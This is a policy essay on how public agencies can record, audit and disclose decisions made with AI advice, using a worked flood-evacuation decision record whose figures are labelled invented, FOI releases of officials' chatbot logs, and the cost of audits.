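The record needs to include the AI's answer because the agency may not be able to produce it again. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains that a language model chooses each fragment of text by sampling from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose an assistant recommends refusing a claim, but recommends approving it in 14 of 30 reruns. The claimant could fairly argue that the refusal was close to a coin toss,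 but only if the agency had kept the prompt and could still run the same version of the model. If an appeal takes six months and the supplier retires the model after four, those reruns will be impossible unless the contract requires the supplier to keep the model available for longer.

Recording version numbers also limits the damage from a faulty version. If an auditor finds that one version misread bank statements for three weeks in March, an agency with good logs can reopen the 1,300 claims that version handled. An agency without them might have to reopen 200,000 claims or none. Caputo worries that a court order setting aside every decision that involved a flawed system could overwhelm an agency and leave millions of people waiting, including many whom the flaw never affected. Logs would let a judge issue a narrower order.

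A raw log may run to 80 pages, most of them retrieved documents, so a busy official cannot easily learn from it why she should accept the advice. She also needs a short account of the reasoning, written so that its weak points are easy to find.

### A standard for human advice

American intelligence agencies developed such a form for human analysts. In 2002 they wrongly told policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and in 2004 Congress ordered better standards for analysis. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. They must also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones.

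A flood recommendation that met this standard would include a notice to the governor that one of the twelve gauges was offline. It would make clear that the levee's strength was not measured but assumed to be unchanged since its last inspection. It would also include the same model's estimate from that morning, which put the risk at 8%, and explain the rise.

The directive assigns probability ranges to words so that readers don't have to guess what an analyst means. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. An analyst would be correct to call a levee failure with a 30% chance "unlikely", and a governor who saw only that word might tell everyone to stay. But evacuation would start to save lives on balance at a probability of 2.5%, and 30% is twelve times that. A record for an official therefore needs both the probability and the threshold for acting on it.

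The directive also separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement. A 30% estimate based on eleven gauges deserves more confidence than the same estimate based on one. A single score like the targeting system's 0.94 can't express both.

A language model can easily imitate this format. If an agency tells it to list its assumptions, it will produce a list whether or not those assumptions affected its answer. Entries that software can fill in directly from the logs, such as the sources, the model version and the previous forecast, are more trustworthy than the ones the model composes.

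### Questions for an artificial expert

The critical questions that Douglas Walton and his co-authors collected can be used to test the argument itself. Henselmans and colleagues worked mainly with thirteen of their argument types, including arguments from analogy, popular opinion and expert opinion. The argument from expert opinion fits AI advice particularly well, because an official who accepts a forecast on the grounds that the system is usually right is relying on it as an expert. Walton's work includes six questions for testing that kind of reliance.

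| Question about an expert | Version for the flood model | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is the expert? | How often have its forecasts been right? | System record |
| Is this the expert's field? | Has anyone tested it on a river this high? | System record |
| What did the expert actually assert? | That the levee might fail, or that the town should leave? | Recommendation record |
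| Is the expert trustworthy? | Did its developers penalise missed floods more than false alarms? | System record |
| Do other experts agree? | What does the state hydrologist think? | Decision record |
| What evidence supports the assertion? | Which gauges and rainfall forecast did it use? | Recommendation record |

Asking what the expert asserted is especially useful when the expert is a model that outputs a score, because a person must still decide what score justifies acting. If a flood model gave only a 30% chance of failure, the agency should be able to identify who decided that 30% was enough to move 8,000 people.

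The type of argument determines the questions, so an office can't quietly choose the easy ones. But its staff should look for the answers in sources other than the model. Models are good at generating defenses of their own arguments in response to such questions, so fluent replies from the same model would add little.

### What the official did with the advice

The CRAFT principles are a useful starting point for decision records. Fourie and colleagues published them in July 2026 for policymakers who use language models, and the name stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. An official who followed them could record what she used the model for, which of its claims she checked against original sources, and whose views it probably under-represented. The principles also require a specific person to answer for each decision the model contributed to.

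Fourie and colleagues want more disclosure as the model's role grows. They argue that using a model without saying so isn't plagiarism, because its text has no author. They want disclosure because people need to understand how officials made a policy before they can accept it as legitimate. Under this approach, an official who had a chatbot correct the grammar in a letter might need one line of disclosure, while an official who asked it which of three clinics to close should disclose the prompt and the answer.

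Their own paper ends with such a disclosure. They used a language model to collect and synthesise sources, criticise parts of the document, draft the summary table and help with the final editing, and they take responsibility for the result. This is more than most policy papers disclose, and probably enough for a short set of principles. But they don't name the model or mention any of its advice that they rejected, and the record of a decision to close a clinic would need to include both.

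Naming a responsible person is valuable only if that person had the time and authority to refuse. A decision record should therefore show when the official received the advice, when she signed, and what she did in between. It should also include the best argument against the decision and any disagreement among her staff. The draft procedures for Australian commanders would produce a similar record for every strike based on AI advice.

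Officials should record their reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it, so that accepting isn't the easier option for tired staff. Caputo suggests randomly auditing officials' responses and looking for people who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them or who never override the system. The times in the decision records would make such audits easy.

### Public access to chatbot logs

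Some officials' conversations with chatbots are already public. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department had refused an earlier request that included his private use, and released only what he had asked in his official role.

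Later that year, the American public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used Washington State's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. The logs showed that city staff used the chatbot for work including policy documents and emails to residents.

Freedom of information laws generally apply to what a public body holds, whatever software produced it, so a chatbot conversation about official business can be a public record, though its release isn't guaranteed. American federal agencies can withhold internal deliberations that came before a decision, and the British Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for policy still under development. A request will also probably come too late if an agency's chatbot deletes conversations after 30 days, or if a minister uses a personal account and clears it.

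A good argument for some privacy is that a minister who expects a headline about his question on antimatter may stop asking basic questions and make worse decisions. But logs can reveal what the official reasons leave out, as the ChatGPT prompt did in the humanities case. A sensible compromise would be to keep all official conversations with AI for as long as someone could challenge a related decision, and to release on request those that contributed to a decision.

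Even a full log shows only what an official asked and what the model replied. Nobody could tell from Kyle's conversations whether he acted on the answer about small businesses. The public would need a decision record to find that out.

### A record for the flood

The governor's office could fit all three records on about two pages. The figures here are invented.

| Record | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
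| System | Role | Flood model 4.2 estimates the risk, a language model drafts the advice, and the governor decides |
| System | Past results | Levees failed in 17 of 60 earlier cases with scores between 20% and 40% |
| System | Known limit | No test on rivers above 7.9 metres |
| System | Last change | Retrained on 3 March; results on the fixed test cases did not change |
| Recommendation | Time and data | 17:20; 11 of 12 gauges and the 16:00 rainfall forecast |
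| Recommendation | Advice | 30% chance of levee failure; evacuate all 8,000 residents before midnight |
| Recommendation | Stated reasons | River crests at 7.6 metres at 02:00; one road out; nursing home needs six hours |
| Recommendation | Main assumption | The levee is as strong as at its May inspection |
| Recommendation | Alternative | Evacuate only the low streets; rejected because the hospital has a single access road |
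| Decision | Legal power | State emergency act, which allows evacuation when there is an imminent threat to life |
| Decision | Checks | Deputy confirmed on a map that the road floods at about 02:00; hydrologist, without using the model, put the risk at 10% to 20% |
| Decision | Reason | Failure would kill about 40 people who stayed; moving patients would cause about one death |
| Decision | Disagreement | Emergency director wanted to wait for the 20:00 forecast |
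| Decision | Reply | Waiting would leave the nursing home evacuating until 02:00, when the road floods |
| Decision | Not known | Whether last week's high water weakened the levee |
| Decision | Signature | Governor, 18:00, 40 minutes after receiving the advice |

A judge would want to know whether the governor had the power to give the order, and whether she made the decision herself on adequate evidence. The entries for the statute, the map and the hydrologist are directly relevant. The disagreement is the best evidence that she thought about the advice, because she gave her emergency director a reason that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

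The legislator asked why she believed the model. He would find that its earlier scores had been about right. Seventeen failures in 60 cases is 28%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 41%, but even 18% is far above 2.5%. He could also see that she had a second opinion from the hydrologist, whose estimate of 10% was lower than the model's. At that rate, the evacuation would still save about four lives and cause one death.

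A resident could learn from the record why she had to leave even though the levee would probably hold, and why the order covered her street on the hill as well as the low-lying ones. She could dispute the estimate of 40 deaths, which the record states without explaining. The office should attach the calculation behind that estimate, since the decision depends on the estimate at least as much as on the model's figure.

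The record wouldn't show whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation, or how much weight the model gave to each gauge. An engineer could investigate that by rerunning version 4.2 on the saved data. A legislator who suspected that the state evacuated rich towns sooner than poor ones would need the records of many floods. The record also wouldn't help the shop owner get compensation for a lost week of trade.

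In an emergency, officials don't have an hour to spend on paperwork. The engineers could write the system entries months earlier, and software could log the time, data and advice automatically. An aide would need to write only the decision entries, about 100 words, while the governor was on the phone with the hydrologist.

### Two hundred pages to change one number

In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered its annual limit for fine soot from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9. Caputo reports that changing this one number took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. The rule's preamble ran to 200 pages, although the law requires a "concise general statement". He blames procedures that have accumulated over decades, and agencies that write to survive lawsuits instead of to inform the public. If lawyers could attack a Dossier in court, its writers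 might well make it long and defensive too.

Caputo answers that one audit can serve for many decisions, and that checking an AI system's work usually costs less than doing the work. Oversight should then cost less per decision as agencies use more AI. He accepts that this might be wrong, and that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with model complexity.

Rough figures suggest it might fail where agencies make few decisions or suppliers update their models often. If a Dossier costs $400,000, a national benefits agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year would pay $2 per decision in the first year, while a county that makes 400 would pay $1,000. Counties could share a Dossier, but each would still have to test the system on its own residents. If a supplier changed its model every two weeks and each new audit cost $50,000, the national agency would spend $1.3 million a year on audits.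 Automated tests on a fixed set of cases would have to replace most of them.

Many published records may have few readers, but a record can still be useful, since one lawyer or journalist who finds a mistake in it can help thousands of people. They have to be able to find the record first. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (February 2026) said that many Australian government bodies' mandatory AI statements were hard to find or uninformative. A letter refusing a benefit should therefore link to the record of the AI system involved.

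The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how much British records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is the better measure, because a reassuring record of a bad system could increase trust. A more demanding test would give people records containing a serious flaw and count how many notice it.

A form can also encourage officials to invent reasons. Das and colleagues warn of accountability turning into "performative compliance", and a language model can now complete every box in seconds. The best defence is to ask for details that can be checked against evidence outside the form. An auditor can phone the hydrologist and ask whether the governor's office called at 17:45, but cannot check a statement like "the governor carefully considered all relevant factors". Caputo would also check whether the evidence a model cites is in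 the file, and compare its claims about what drove a decision with its behaviour in similar cases. An agency could run these checks on 50 randomly chosen records out of 2,000 without adding to the form.

Suppliers may refuse to provide information that belongs in the record. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments leave out information that would harm someone's commercial interests. That may protect a legitimate secret, but a reader can't tell whether the missing details would have mattered. Caputo would make agencies state what they left out and why, and would let judges and the challenger's experts see the missing information under a confidentiality order from the court. He thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions that affect people's rights.

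When a department buys software, Canada's directive requires the supplier to deliver every released version to the department, and the government keeps the right to test the software and have outside auditors examine it. This works well for a program that runs on the department's own computers. The supplier of a commercial language model is unlikely to hand the model over, so a department that uses one may have to settle for a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions running and give auditors access to them.
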